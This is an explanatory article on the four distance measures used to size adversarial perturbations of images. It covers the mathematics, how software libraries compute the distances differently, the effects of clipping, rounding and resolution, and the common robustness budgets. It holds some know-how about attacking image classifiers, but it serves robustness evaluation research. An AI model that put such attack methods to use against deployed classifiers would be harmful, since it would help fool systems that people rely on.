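# Hamming, Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev distances as measures of image perturbation

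## Images as lists of numbers, and four ways to measure a change

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures to map the numbers that make up an image to the right label. Small, deliberate changes to those numbers can often make the network return a wrong label, even when a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found this in every network they studied and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples".

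To claim that a classifier withstands small changes to an image, one must specify how to compute the size of a change and how large a change still counts as small. Researchers mostly use one of four measures: the number of changed pixels (Hamming distance), the sum of the absolute changes (Manhattan distance), the square root of the sum of the squared changes (Euclidean distance), or the largest absolute change (Chebyshev distance). These measures can rank two changes differently, so a classifier may withstand changes that are small by one measure and fail badly on changes that are small by another.

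### From picture to vector to label

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A grey pixel holds one brightness number, and a colour pixel holds three, for red, green and blue. Image files commonly store each number as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives a *channel value* between 0 and 1, so neighbouring levels are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart.

Writing all the channel values in a fixed order turns the picture into a vector. A grey image of $h$ by $w$ pixels becomes a vector of $hw$ numbers, and a colour image becomes one of $3hw$. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, are grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each has 784 values. CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

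The classifier is a function $f$ that sends each such vector to one of $k$ labels. A network usually computes a score for every label, converts the scores into $k$ numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and returns the label with the largest number. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, show three digits for which their network assigns 0.99 to one label and nearly 0 to the other nine. The scores vary continuously with the input, but the label changes abruptly at the point where one score overtakes another as the largest. A small change is enough to alter the label of an image close to such a point.

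### Perturbation, budget and ball

Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the changed one. The *perturbation* is the difference $\delta = x' - x$, which has one number per channel value, positive where the image got brighter and negative where it got darker. Since $x'$ must also be an image, each of its channel values must stay between 0 and 1. This *box constraint* affects many values in a scanned digit, where most of the background is already at one end of the range and can move in only one direction.

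The *budget* ε is the largest distance from the original that a test or a guarantee allows. The *ball* of radius ε around $x$ is the set of all images within that budget. The word "ball" comes from Euclidean geometry, and under the other three distances the ball isn't round.

An *adversarial example* is an image inside the ball that the classifier labels wrongly although it labelled the original correctly. Without the condition on the original, the classifier's ordinary mistakes would also count as adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, an attacker can get a wrong label on the other 20% without changing them.

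When searching for adversarial examples, researchers either fix the budget and look for a wrongly labelled image inside the ball, or look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. If that smallest perturbation has size $s$, then adversarial examples exist for every budget of $s$ or more and for no smaller budget.

A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which the attacks in use find no adversarial example within the budget. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the attacks succeed on 300 of those 900, its robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack could lower this figure, so it is an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness. A *certificate* gives a lower bound on robustness at a single image by proving that no change within a stated budget alters the classifier's label.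 The lack of a certificate shows little by itself, because the classifier may be robust at that image even if the proof method is too weak to establish it. Interpreting either result requires knowing the distance and the budget used.

### The four distances

Suppose a grey image of 2 by 2 pixels has channel values (0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9). Changing them to (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9) gives the perturbation $\delta$ = (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0).

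| Distance | Symbol | Formula | In words | For this δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | L0 | number of $i$ with $\delta_i \neq 0$ | how many values changed | 2 |
| Manhattan | L1 | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | the total change | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Euclidean | L2 | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | the root of the summed squares | √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.224 |
| Chebyshev | L∞ | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | the largest single change | 0.2 |

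A second perturbation of the same image, (0.3, 0, 0, 0), has a Hamming distance of 1, and its other three distances are all 0.3. By Hamming distance the second change is smaller than the first, by Manhattan distance the two are equal, and by Euclidean and Chebyshev distance the second is larger. The results differ because the second change concentrates in one pixel what the first spreads over two, and the four formulas weight concentration differently. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on learning systems, uses the words "dense" and "sparse" for the two extremes in images. A dense perturbation changes most of the picture, usually by a little, and a sparse one changes only a few places.

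The Hamming distance between colour images can count either pixels or channel values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours has changed, because they see no point in modelling an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another. Others count each changed channel value. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, define L0 as the number of altered pixels. Yet they list an L0 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images, which have only 1,024 pixels, so they evidently count channel values. The same perturbation can therefore have two Hamming distances that differ by a factor of up to three. Here, Hamming distance means the number of changed pixels unless the text states otherwise.

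Carlini and Wagner describe the Euclidean distance as "root-mean-square", but a root mean square divides the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the root, and the formula in the table doesn't. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest Euclidean distance but reported their results as root mean squares. The average distortion for one of their digit networks was 0.058. For a 784-pixel image, that is a Euclidean distance of 0.058 × √784, or about 1.6.

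On real images, the four distances can differ by orders of magnitude. One altered CIFAR-10 picture in the comparison by Puccetti and colleagues has an L0 of 3,072, an L1 of 477.5, an L2 of 10.7 and an L∞ of 0.68. Another picture, from a different attack, has almost the same values (3,072, 478.1, 10.7 and 0.67), but two programs designed to detect manipulated images flagged the second picture and missed the first. This one hand-picked pair doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that two perturbations can nearly match on all four distances and still differ in ways that affect detection. The distances also ignore where the changes are. Shuffling the pixels of the original and the changed image in the same way leaves all four distances the same, so changes that form a visible stripe can have the same distances as changes scattered across the image.

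### Three norms and one count

The Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev distances belong to a single family. For a number $p \geq 1$, the *p-norm* of a vector $v$ is

$$\lVert v\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i \lvert v_i\rvert^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the Manhattan formula and $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean one. The Chebyshev distance is the limit as $p$ grows without bound. To see why, let $M$ be the largest absolute entry and pull it out of the sum:

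$$\lVert v\rVert_p = M\Big(\sum_i (\lvert v_i\rvert / M)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Dividing each entry's absolute value by the largest one, $M$, and raising the results to the power $p$ gives terms that are at most 1, with at least one equal to 1. For $n$ entries, their sum therefore lies between 1 and $n$, and its $p$-th root lies between 1 and $n^{1/p}$. Since $n^{1/p}$ approaches 1 as $p$ rises, the distance, which is $M$ times this root, approaches $M$. For the perturbation (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0), the distance is 0.3, 0.224, 0.208 and 0.203 for $p$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it approaches 0.2 as the largest entry contributes a growing share of the sum.

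A *norm* assigns a length to each vector. Only the zero vector has length zero, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality). Multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the absolute value of that number, so doubling a change doubles its length. A *metric* is more general. It assigns a distance to any two points, which is zero only between a point and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a route through a third point. Every norm gives a metric if the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is defined as $\lVert x' - x\rVert$. Some metrics do not come from a norm, and the Hamming distance is the standard example.

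The Hamming distance is a metric. It is zero only when two images are identical, and it is the same in either order. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from $x$ to $z$ is never more than the distance from $x$ to a third image $y$ plus the distance from $y$ to $z$. If $x$ and $z$ differ at some pixel, $y$ can't agree with both of them there, so that pixel adds at least one to the count from $x$ to $y$ or to the count from $y$ to $z$. Summing over all pixels proves the inequality.

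The Hamming distance is not a norm because it does not scale with the perturbation. Doubling the example perturbation to (0.2, 0, −0.4, 0) doubles the Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev distances to 0.6, 0.447 and 0.4, but the Hamming distance stays at 2.

The name "L0" comes from removing the outer root from the p-norm formula and letting $p$ shrink towards 0. Each non-zero entry, raised to the power $p$, then approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of non-zero entries. For the example perturbation, the sum is 1.65 at $p$ = 0.1 and 1.96 at $p$ = 0.01, approaching 2. However, the p-norm formula defines a norm only when $p$ is at least 1. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, correctly state it for that range, whereas Puccetti and colleagues print it for any $p > 0$. At $p$ = ½, the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) each have length 0.1, but their sum (0.1, 0.1) has length 0.4,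 twice what the triangle inequality permits. Many papers, including Carlini and Wagner's, still say "L0 norm", which is harmless as long as nobody assumes that doubling a perturbation doubles its L0 value.

The four distances give balls of different shapes, which can be drawn on paper for an image with only two channel values. The Chebyshev ball is a square with upright sides, the Euclidean ball is a disc, and the Manhattan ball is a square standing on its corner. The Hamming ball with a budget of 1 is a cross made of two straight lines through the original image, one for each value that might change. The lines extend to the limits set by the box constraint, because the Hamming distance restricts how many values change but not how much each one changes.

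A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The cross is not convex, but the other three shapes are, as is the ball of every norm. The perturbations (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both lie on the cross, but the point halfway between them, (0.05, 0.05), changes two values and falls outside. A convex ball is far easier to search by gradual steps, which is one reason Chen and colleagues describe the Manhattan distance as a popular convex stand-in for the count.

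### How the distances entered the field

The Euclidean distance came first, in a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest perturbation by that measure that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the Chebyshev distance in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), reasoning that a classifier should ignore changes finer than the precision of the stored image. Papernot and colleagues introduced the Hamming distance in 2015, though they called it "distortion" and gave it as a percentage. On average they had to change 4.02% of a digit's 784 pixels, or about 32 of them. The Manhattan distance followed in 2017, when Chen and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of it and the squared Euclidean distance.

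This order describes when each distance became a recognised option for attacking neural networks, but Manhattan distance had been used earlier. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) applied a Manhattan budget to MNIST digits, against an older type of classifier, and allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn nearly 20 pixels from black to white. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) worked out formulas for Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev budgets, though the methods they list for their tests on digits use only Euclidean and Chebyshev. Chen and colleagues claimed only that nobody had "rigorously explored" adversarial examples based on L1, which seems fair.

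The general idea of a budget is older still. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues let the choice of distance depend on the application, and wanted it to reflect the attacker's effort or cost. They noted that most earlier work had limited either the number of modifications or their total cost. The first limit is in substance a Hamming budget, and the second is close to a Manhattan budget. Both come from work on problems like spam filtering, where the attacker edits words and human eyesight is not a factor.

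### Two meanings of "small"

People usually want a small distance between two images to reflect something about human sight. That could mean either that a person wouldn't notice the change or that the image still shows the same thing.

The early papers use two criteria, often together: people cannot see the change, and the object's category stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible and also argue that a small perturbation cannot change the category of the object in the picture. Papernot and colleagues want altered images that people still classify correctly "(or not distinguishable)", as if either would be enough. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still mixes criteria. It introduces adversarial examples as pairs of pictures that look identical to the human eye, then restates this as a very small norm of the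 difference. The restatement assumes that the norm matches what people see, but Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly.

If a viewer can't tell two pictures apart, then for that viewer they show the same thing, but two pictures can also show the same thing when the difference between them is visible. Budgets in use allow both kinds of change. For a photograph, Goodfellow and colleagues used a Chebyshev budget of 0.007, which matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after their network's conversion, and they describe the change as imperceptible. For MNIST digits they used 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, which anyone would notice. They defend this larger budget only on the grounds that the image still shows the same digit, since each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

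The second question also affects the definition of an adversarial example. Treating every changed label in the ball as an error assumes that the original label stays correct throughout the ball. If the budget is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a classifier that labels the altered image "8" is correct, but a test based on distance alone counts this as an error.

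## Computing the distances and converting between them

Turning one black pixel white in a 32-by-32 colour image gives a Euclidean distance of √3, or about 1.73, when channel values run from 0 to 1. For the same pair of images, software can also return 442 if the values run from 0 to 255, 7.7 if a common input normalization has not been undone, 3 if the function leaves out the square root, or 0.031 if it averages over the 3,072 channel values before taking the root. A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing which of these numbers it limits.

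### Five steps, in order

Comparable distances require putting both images on the 0-to-1 scale, undoing any normalisation, applying the box constraint and rounding to 8 bits before measuring. Skipping a step produces a wrong distance, rarely with an error message, and the mistake often makes the classifier look better than it is.

Converting images from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies the Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev distances by 255 but does not change the Hamming distance. If a tester applies a Euclidean budget of 0.5 to images stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, every attack fails, because the smallest possible change has size 1. The robust accuracy then equals the ordinary accuracy. A Chebyshev budget of 8 on the 0-to-1 scale, by contrast, allows every possible image. Carlini and Wagner avoid this confusion by stating that a grey pixel going from fully off to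 fully on counts as a change of 1.0, not 255. The distance functions in *Foolbox*, a Python toolbox for attacking classifiers (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), divide every value by the width of its allowed range, so both scales give the same answer. Whichever scale the files use, converting the values to ordinary decimal numbers before subtracting prevents errors such as 10 minus 20 wrapping round to 246 in an unsigned 8-bit format.

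Many networks expect *normalised* images, made by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour and dividing by a fixed standard deviation (a measure of spread). For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the code in Foolbox's *Examples* uses means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Subtracting one normalised image from another cancels the means but leaves the difference divided by the standard deviations. A change of 4/255, or 0.0157, becomes 0.0685 in red, 0.0700 in green and 0.0697 in blue, more than four times its size before normalisation.

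A tester who limits the normalised values to a change of 4/255 therefore allows a change of only about 0.9 of a brightness level in the actual picture. The attack gets less than a quarter of the intended budget, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. The box constraint also fails on normalised values. Normalised red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25, and forcing them into the range 0 to 1 would turn a black pixel mid-grey. Multiplying each value by its channel's standard deviation and adding back the mean undoes the normalisation. Foolbox's example avoids these problems by passing the means and standard deviations to the library as a preprocessing step, so that the attack works on pictures with values from 0 to 1 and the library normalises them afterwards. The current version of Foolbox also has a function that changes the scale of a model's input and adjusts the preprocessing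 to match.

Applying the box constraint, or clipping, means replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Take a 32-by-32 colour image in which a quarter of the pixels are pure white, and add 8/255 to every channel value. Before clipping, all 1,024 pixels change, the Manhattan distance is 96.4 and the Euclidean distance is 1.74. Clipping returns the white pixels to their original values, so only 768 pixels change and the distances fall to 72.3 and 1.51. Clipping never increases any of the four distances, because the original lies inside the box and clipping moves any out-of-range value back towards it. Skipping this step can therefore overstate the size of the change, and it can mean testing the classifier on something that isn't an image.

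The next step is rounding, because an 8-bit file can hold only 256 levels per channel value. Carlini and Wagner search among decimal values and then round each one to the nearest level. If every value shifts by 0.4 of a level, the Hamming distance is 1,024 before rounding and 0 after it, while a shift of 0.6 becomes a full level. Rounding moves each value by up to half a level, so on 3,072 values it can change the Manhattan distance by up to 6.0 and the Euclidean distance by up to 0.11, which are large amounts next to the usual budgets of 12 and 0.5. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects whether an attack succeeds if the attack changes values by 0.1. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, so they count a success only if the image is still misclassified after rounding. Rounding matters most for the Hamming distance, because otherwise a difference of 0.00000001 left by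 a change of number format counts as a changed pixel.

Rounding can also push an image over its budget. If the original's pixel values are whole levels and the Chebyshev budget is 8/255, a change within the budget still fits after rounding. With a budget of 0.031, which equals 7.9 levels, a change that uses the full budget rounds up to 8 and exceeds it. The two budgets differ by about 1%, but on 8-bit images 0.031 allows a change of seven levels and 8/255 allows eight. The leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public comparison of robust classifiers, marks several entries that use 0.031 instead of 8/255. Rounding towards the original instead of to the nearest level avoids the overshoot under all four distances, though it weakens the attack a little.

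After these steps, a few quick checks catch most mistakes. The usage instructions in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, include an example test with a budget of 8/255. It ends by printing the largest Chebyshev distance of any altered image (0.03137), the lowest and highest channel values (0 and 1), and the number of undefined values (0). A wrong scale or a forgotten normalisation would usually show up in one of these figures.

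### What the software returns

Library functions with similar names compute different things even with clean images, and the Hamming distance causes the most confusion. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, while Papernot and colleagues count each colour channel separately in their saliency-map attack, so one pixel can contribute 3. Carlini and Wagner report results under both conventions when they compare their attack with that one.

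Library functions generally count changed channel values rather than pixels. Rauber and colleagues define L0 as the number of vector entries that differ. With $p$ set to 0, *torch.dist*, a distance function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, returns 4 for two lists that differ in all four entries. *distances.py*, a file of distance functions in a public code repository, flattens each image into one list before counting. Counting pixels requires keeping the three colours of each pixel together and counting the pixel once if any of them differs. A published count of 96 channel values can't be converted exactly to a pixel count, because it could mean anything from 32 pixels changed in all three colours to 96 pixels changed in one colour each.

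The other common discrepancy is between sums and averages. In place of the Manhattan and Euclidean distances, Rauber and colleagues define a mean absolute distance and a mean squared distance, which for $N$ channel values are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i^2.$$

Foolbox 2.3 still lists the mean absolute distance and the mean squared distance (MSE). Multiplying the mean absolute distance by $N$, the number of values averaged, gives the Manhattan distance, and the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{N \times \text{MSE}}$. PyTorch and *distances.py* use sums and take the root, so they return the distances as defined here. The minkowski_distance_p function in SciPy, a library for scientific computing, also uses sums but omits the root to save time, so with $p = 2$ it returns the square of the Euclidean distance.

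For the single pixel turned from black to white, the four pieces of software give these results:

| Software | Hamming | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauber and colleagues | 3 | 0.00098 (averaged) | 0.00098 (averaged, no root) | 1 |
| *distances.py* | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| PyTorch, torch.dist | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| SciPy, minkowski_distance_p | none | 3 | 3 (no root) | 1 |

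None of them gives a Hamming distance of 1.

Tests usually run on many images at once. *distances.py* returns one distance per image, but the PyTorch function treats its whole input as a single vector. For a batch of 100 images, each altered by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, it returns 0.5 × √100 = 5.

An average over a test set also depends on whether the distances or their squares were averaged. Rauber and colleagues measure a classifier's robustness by the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools it. If that size is 1 for one image and 3 for another in Euclidean distance, the average is 2. Averaging the squared distances gives 5, whose square root is about 2.24. A reader who has only the average squared distance cannot calculate the average distance without the figures for the individual images. This is a good reason to follow Rauber and colleagues' request that users report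 the distance measure and the software version with their results.

### Three changes that the Euclidean distance hardly tells apart

This example compares three changes to a 32-by-32 colour image. The first turns one black pixel white. The second shifts every channel value by 8/255, assuming that all the values stay within the valid range. The third changes 32 pixels by 45/255 in each of their three channels.

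| Change | Hamming (pixels) | Hamming (channel values) | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 32 pixels by 45/255 | 32 | 96 | 16.9 | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

In the middle row, for example, 32 pixels have 96 channel values, and each value changes by 45/255, or 0.176. The Manhattan distance is 96 × 0.176 = 16.9, and the Euclidean distance is √96 × 0.176 = 1.73.

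The Euclidean distances differ by less than 1%. The Manhattan distances differ by a factor of 32, and so do the Chebyshev distances, but the white pixel is the smallest change by Manhattan distance and the largest by Chebyshev distance. This is because when $k$ channel values each change by $c$, the Manhattan distance is $kc$, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{k}\,c$ and the Chebyshev distance is $c$. Changing 100 times as many values by a tenth as much therefore leaves the Euclidean distance the same, multiplies the Manhattan distance by 10 and divides the Chebyshev distance by 10.

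Real perturbations usually mix strong and weak changes, and each distance responds to a different part of the mixture. If all the other pixels in the image with the white pixel also shift by one level, 1/255, the Hamming distance rises from 1 to 1,024 and the Manhattan distance from 3 to 15.0. The Euclidean distance rises only from 1.732 to 1.746, and the Chebyshev distance stays at 1. A faint change across the whole picture, such as compression can cause, is therefore enough to make the Hamming distance useless for describing what an attacker did.

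### How far one distance limits another

Given one distance, how large or small can the others be? If a perturbation $\delta$ changes $k$ channel values, then

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\le\; k\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty.$$

Let $M$ be the largest absolute change, which is the Chebyshev distance. The sum of squares includes $M^2$, and its other terms can't be negative, so the Euclidean distance is at least $M$.

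Squaring the Manhattan distance gives the sum of the squared changes plus twice the product of each pair of absolute changes. Those products can't be negative, so the squared Manhattan distance is at least as large as the sum of squares.

For the next step, let $a = \lVert\delta\rVert_1 / k$ be the average absolute change among the $k$ values that changed. A sum of squares is never negative, so

$$0 \;\le\; \sum_{i:\,\delta_i\ne 0} (\lvert\delta_i\rvert - a)^2 \;=\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_1^2}{k}.$$

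Rearranging and taking the square root gives $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le \sqrt{k}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. Each of the $k$ squares is at most $M^2$, so the Euclidean distance is at most $\sqrt{k}\,M$. Multiplying both sides by $\sqrt{k}$ gives $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le kM$.

If only one channel value changes, all five expressions are equal. If several values change by equal amounts, the last three are equal, as in every row of the table above. If $k$ is unreported, the total number of channel values replaces it, and the limits become loose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so the Manhattan distance can be anything from 1 to 55.4 times the Euclidean distance.

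The inequalities can also be used in reverse to check published figures. The third implies that at least $(\lVert\delta\rVert_1/\lVert\delta\rVert_2)^2$ channel values changed. Puccetti and colleagues list an altered CIFAR-10 picture with a Manhattan distance of 1,795.76, a Euclidean distance of 33.87 and an L0 of 3,072. It comes from the elastic-net attack by Chen and colleagues, whose Manhattan term favours sparse changes. Even so, the squared ratio is about 2,800, so at least that many values must have changed, and most of the 3,072 changes cannot be negligibly small. No such test can show whether the remaining 270 or so are negligible.

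Under the box constraint, no value can change by more than 1, so each squared change is at most as large as the absolute change. The squared Euclidean distance is therefore at most the Manhattan distance. For example, if the Manhattan distance is 12, the Euclidean distance can be at most √12, or about 3.46, compared with 12 without the constraint.

### Corners, and what the box cuts off

These inequalities describe how the balls fit inside one another. For a single colour pixel with three channels, the Chebyshev ball is a cube, the Euclidean ball is round, and the Manhattan ball is an octahedron (two square pyramids joined at their bases). At each of the cube's eight corners, all three channels have changed by the full budget, while at each of the octahedron's six, one channel has changed by the full budget and the other two are unchanged.

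For an image with 3,072 channel values, the Manhattan ball has 6,144 corners, two for each value. The Chebyshev ball has $2^{3072}$ corners, a number with 925 digits, and each is 55.4 times as far from the original image in Euclidean distance as the centre of a face. An attack that moves as far as it can in the most promising direction tends to end at a corner if the ball has any, which is why Chebyshev budgets usually produce dense perturbations and Manhattan budgets produce sparse ones. The Euclidean ball has no corners, so it favours neither dense nor sparse perturbations.

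With a budget of one pixel, the Hamming ball consists of 1,024 three-dimensional cubes, one per pixel, each containing every colour that the pixel could take. The cubes have only the original image in common. In 8-bit files, the ball contains about 17 billion altered images. The Chebyshev ball with a budget of 8/255 allows 17 settings for each value that is at least eight levels from both ends of the range. If that holds for all 3,072 values, the ball contains $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits. Someone could in principle test every image in the Hamming ball, but the Chebyshev ball contains far too many to test this way.

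An attacker may use only the images in the part of the ball that lies inside the box. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows a Manhattan ball of radius 1 around a random point in a cube with sides of length 1, and then the part of the ball inside the cube. The two solids look quite different. The box cuts the Manhattan ball most severely because the usual Manhattan budget is so large. With a budget of 12, reaching a corner of the ball would mean changing one channel value by 12, but the whole range has a width of 1, so the box removes all 6,144 corners.

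New corners appear where the box cuts the ball. At these corners, most values are unchanged, some have moved all the way to 0 or 1, and at most one has stopped partway. On an image with uniformly random values, the room to move in a given direction averages one half, so using up a budget of 12 this way takes about 24 values. Croce and Hein calculate the expected number of values changed by the best step against a linear approximation of the network. For budgets in the usual range, it is somewhat more than twice the budget. The sparsest changes that use a full Manhattan budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 therefore alter a few dozen values strongly, rather than just one. Croce and Hein also prove that attack programs that ignore the box until the end can miss parts of the ball that lie inside the box.

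The valid pixel range restricts a Chebyshev budget of 8/255 much less on an ordinary photograph, because it affects only values within eight levels of either end. A single channel value can always change by the full Euclidean budget of 0.5 in at least one direction, since every value is at least 0.5 away from one end of the 0-to-1 range.

### The effect of resolution

Doubling an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block repeats every entry of the perturbation four times. The Hamming and Manhattan distances therefore quadruple. The sum of squares also quadruples, so its square root, the Euclidean distance, doubles. The largest entry stays the same, so the Chebyshev distance doesn't change. The white pixel becomes a white block with a Hamming distance of 4, a Manhattan distance of 12, a Euclidean distance of 3.46 and a Chebyshev distance of 1. In general, enlarging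 each side by a factor $s$ multiplies the Hamming and Manhattan distances by $s^2$ and the Euclidean distance by $s$.

Enlarging an image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies each side by 7. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one, and a Manhattan budget of 12 corresponds to 588. Applying a CIFAR-10 budget unchanged to photographs of the larger size therefore restricts the attacker much more, except under the Chebyshev distance.

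*Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) recommends the Chebyshev distance for comparing images of different sizes for this reason. It also considers dividing the Euclidean distance by the number of channel values $n$, but warns that this can understate the distortion when $n$ is large. For a uniform shift by $c$, the Euclidean distance is $c\sqrt{n}$, so dividing by $n$ gives $c/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as the image grows. The same shift of 8/255 gives 0.00057 for a 32 by 32 image and 0.00008 for a 224 by 224 image. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ instead gives the root mean square, which is 0.031 at both sizes.

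The root mean square removes the effect of image size only if the perturbation grows with the image. Changing one black pixel to white gives a Euclidean distance of 1.73 at any resolution, so the root mean square falls from 0.031 at 32 by 32 to 0.0045 at 224 by 224. The Chebyshev distance stays fixed when an image is enlarged, but the same Chebyshev limit allows larger Euclidean distances in larger images. At 224 by 224, a limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 12.2, seven times as much as at 32 by 32.

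Shrinking an image changes the distances less predictably. Suppose a program halves the width and height by averaging each two-by-two block, and the perturbation is a fine checkerboard that alternates between +8/255 and −8/255. The perturbation averages to zero in every block, so all four distances become zero. Distances should therefore be measured at the size at which the attacker changes the image, and a report should state that size and any later resizing. Resizing can also change results that don't involve a distance. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected a test of ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images. The test had needlessly resized and cropped images that were already 224 by 224, and correcting this changed which classifiers ranked first and second.

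### Common budgets and their equivalents

RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with a Chebyshev budget of 8/255 and, separately, a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Croce and colleagues' example command for ImageNet uses a Chebyshev budget of 4/255. Croce and Hein describe a Manhattan budget of 12 as common for CIFAR-10. These budgets are conventions and don't establish whether a person would notice the change.

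No budget has an exact equivalent in another distance, but the inequalities give a lower and an upper limit. The table below lists both in each cell outside the budget's own column. A perturbation no larger than the lower limit always fits the budget, and one larger than the upper limit never does. Between the limits, whether it fits depends on how the change is spread over the image.

| Images and budget | Hamming (pixels) | Manhattan | Euclidean | Chebyshev |
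|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Chebyshev 8/255 | 0 to 1,024 | 0.031 to 96.4 | 0.031 to 1.74 | **0.031** |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 0 to 1,024 | 0.5 to 27.7 | **0.5** | 0.0090 to 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Manhattan 12 | 4 to 1,024 | **12** | 0.22 to 3.46 | 0.0039 to 1 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224, Chebyshev 4/255 | 0 to 50,176 | 0.016 to 2,361 | 0.016 to 6.09 | **0.016** |

The upper limits assume that the image has enough room inside the box. An upper limit of 1,024 or 50,176 pixels is the whole picture, so the budget doesn't limit the Hamming distance in those cases. A lower limit of 0 means that changing even one pixel can exceed the budget. The Manhattan budget is the exception, since changing four pixels by any amount uses at most 4 × 3 = 12 of it.

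RobustBench's Euclidean budget of 0.5 and Chebyshev budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 overlap, but neither contains the other. Changing one channel value by 0.5 fits the Euclidean budget but is about 16 times the Chebyshev budget. Shifting every value by 8/255 fits the Chebyshev budget, but its Euclidean distance of 1.74 is about three and a half times the Euclidean budget. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the whole image changes each value by only 2.3 brightness levels. The Manhattan budget is even tighter when every value changes. Moving each value by one level gives a Manhattan distance of 12.05, which slightly exceeds the budget.

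Of the three worked examples, the white pixel fits only the Manhattan budget and the uniform shift fits only the Chebyshev budget. The change to 32 pixels fits none of the budgets, although its Euclidean distance is nearly the same as the other two.

Robust accuracies under different distances aren't directly comparable, because each depends on the size of the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues list one training method, with the same network design, at 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a Chebyshev budget and 84.97% under a Euclidean budget of 0.5. This gap doesn't show that Euclidean robustness is easier to achieve, because a Euclidean budget of 1 would have given a different gap.

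Converting distances for ImageNet also requires the input size. The network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 channel values. At that size, a Chebyshev budget of 4/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to 8.1 and a Manhattan distance of up to 4,207, compared with 6.1 and 2,361 at 224 by 224 pixels.

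## Choosing the distance that fits the threat

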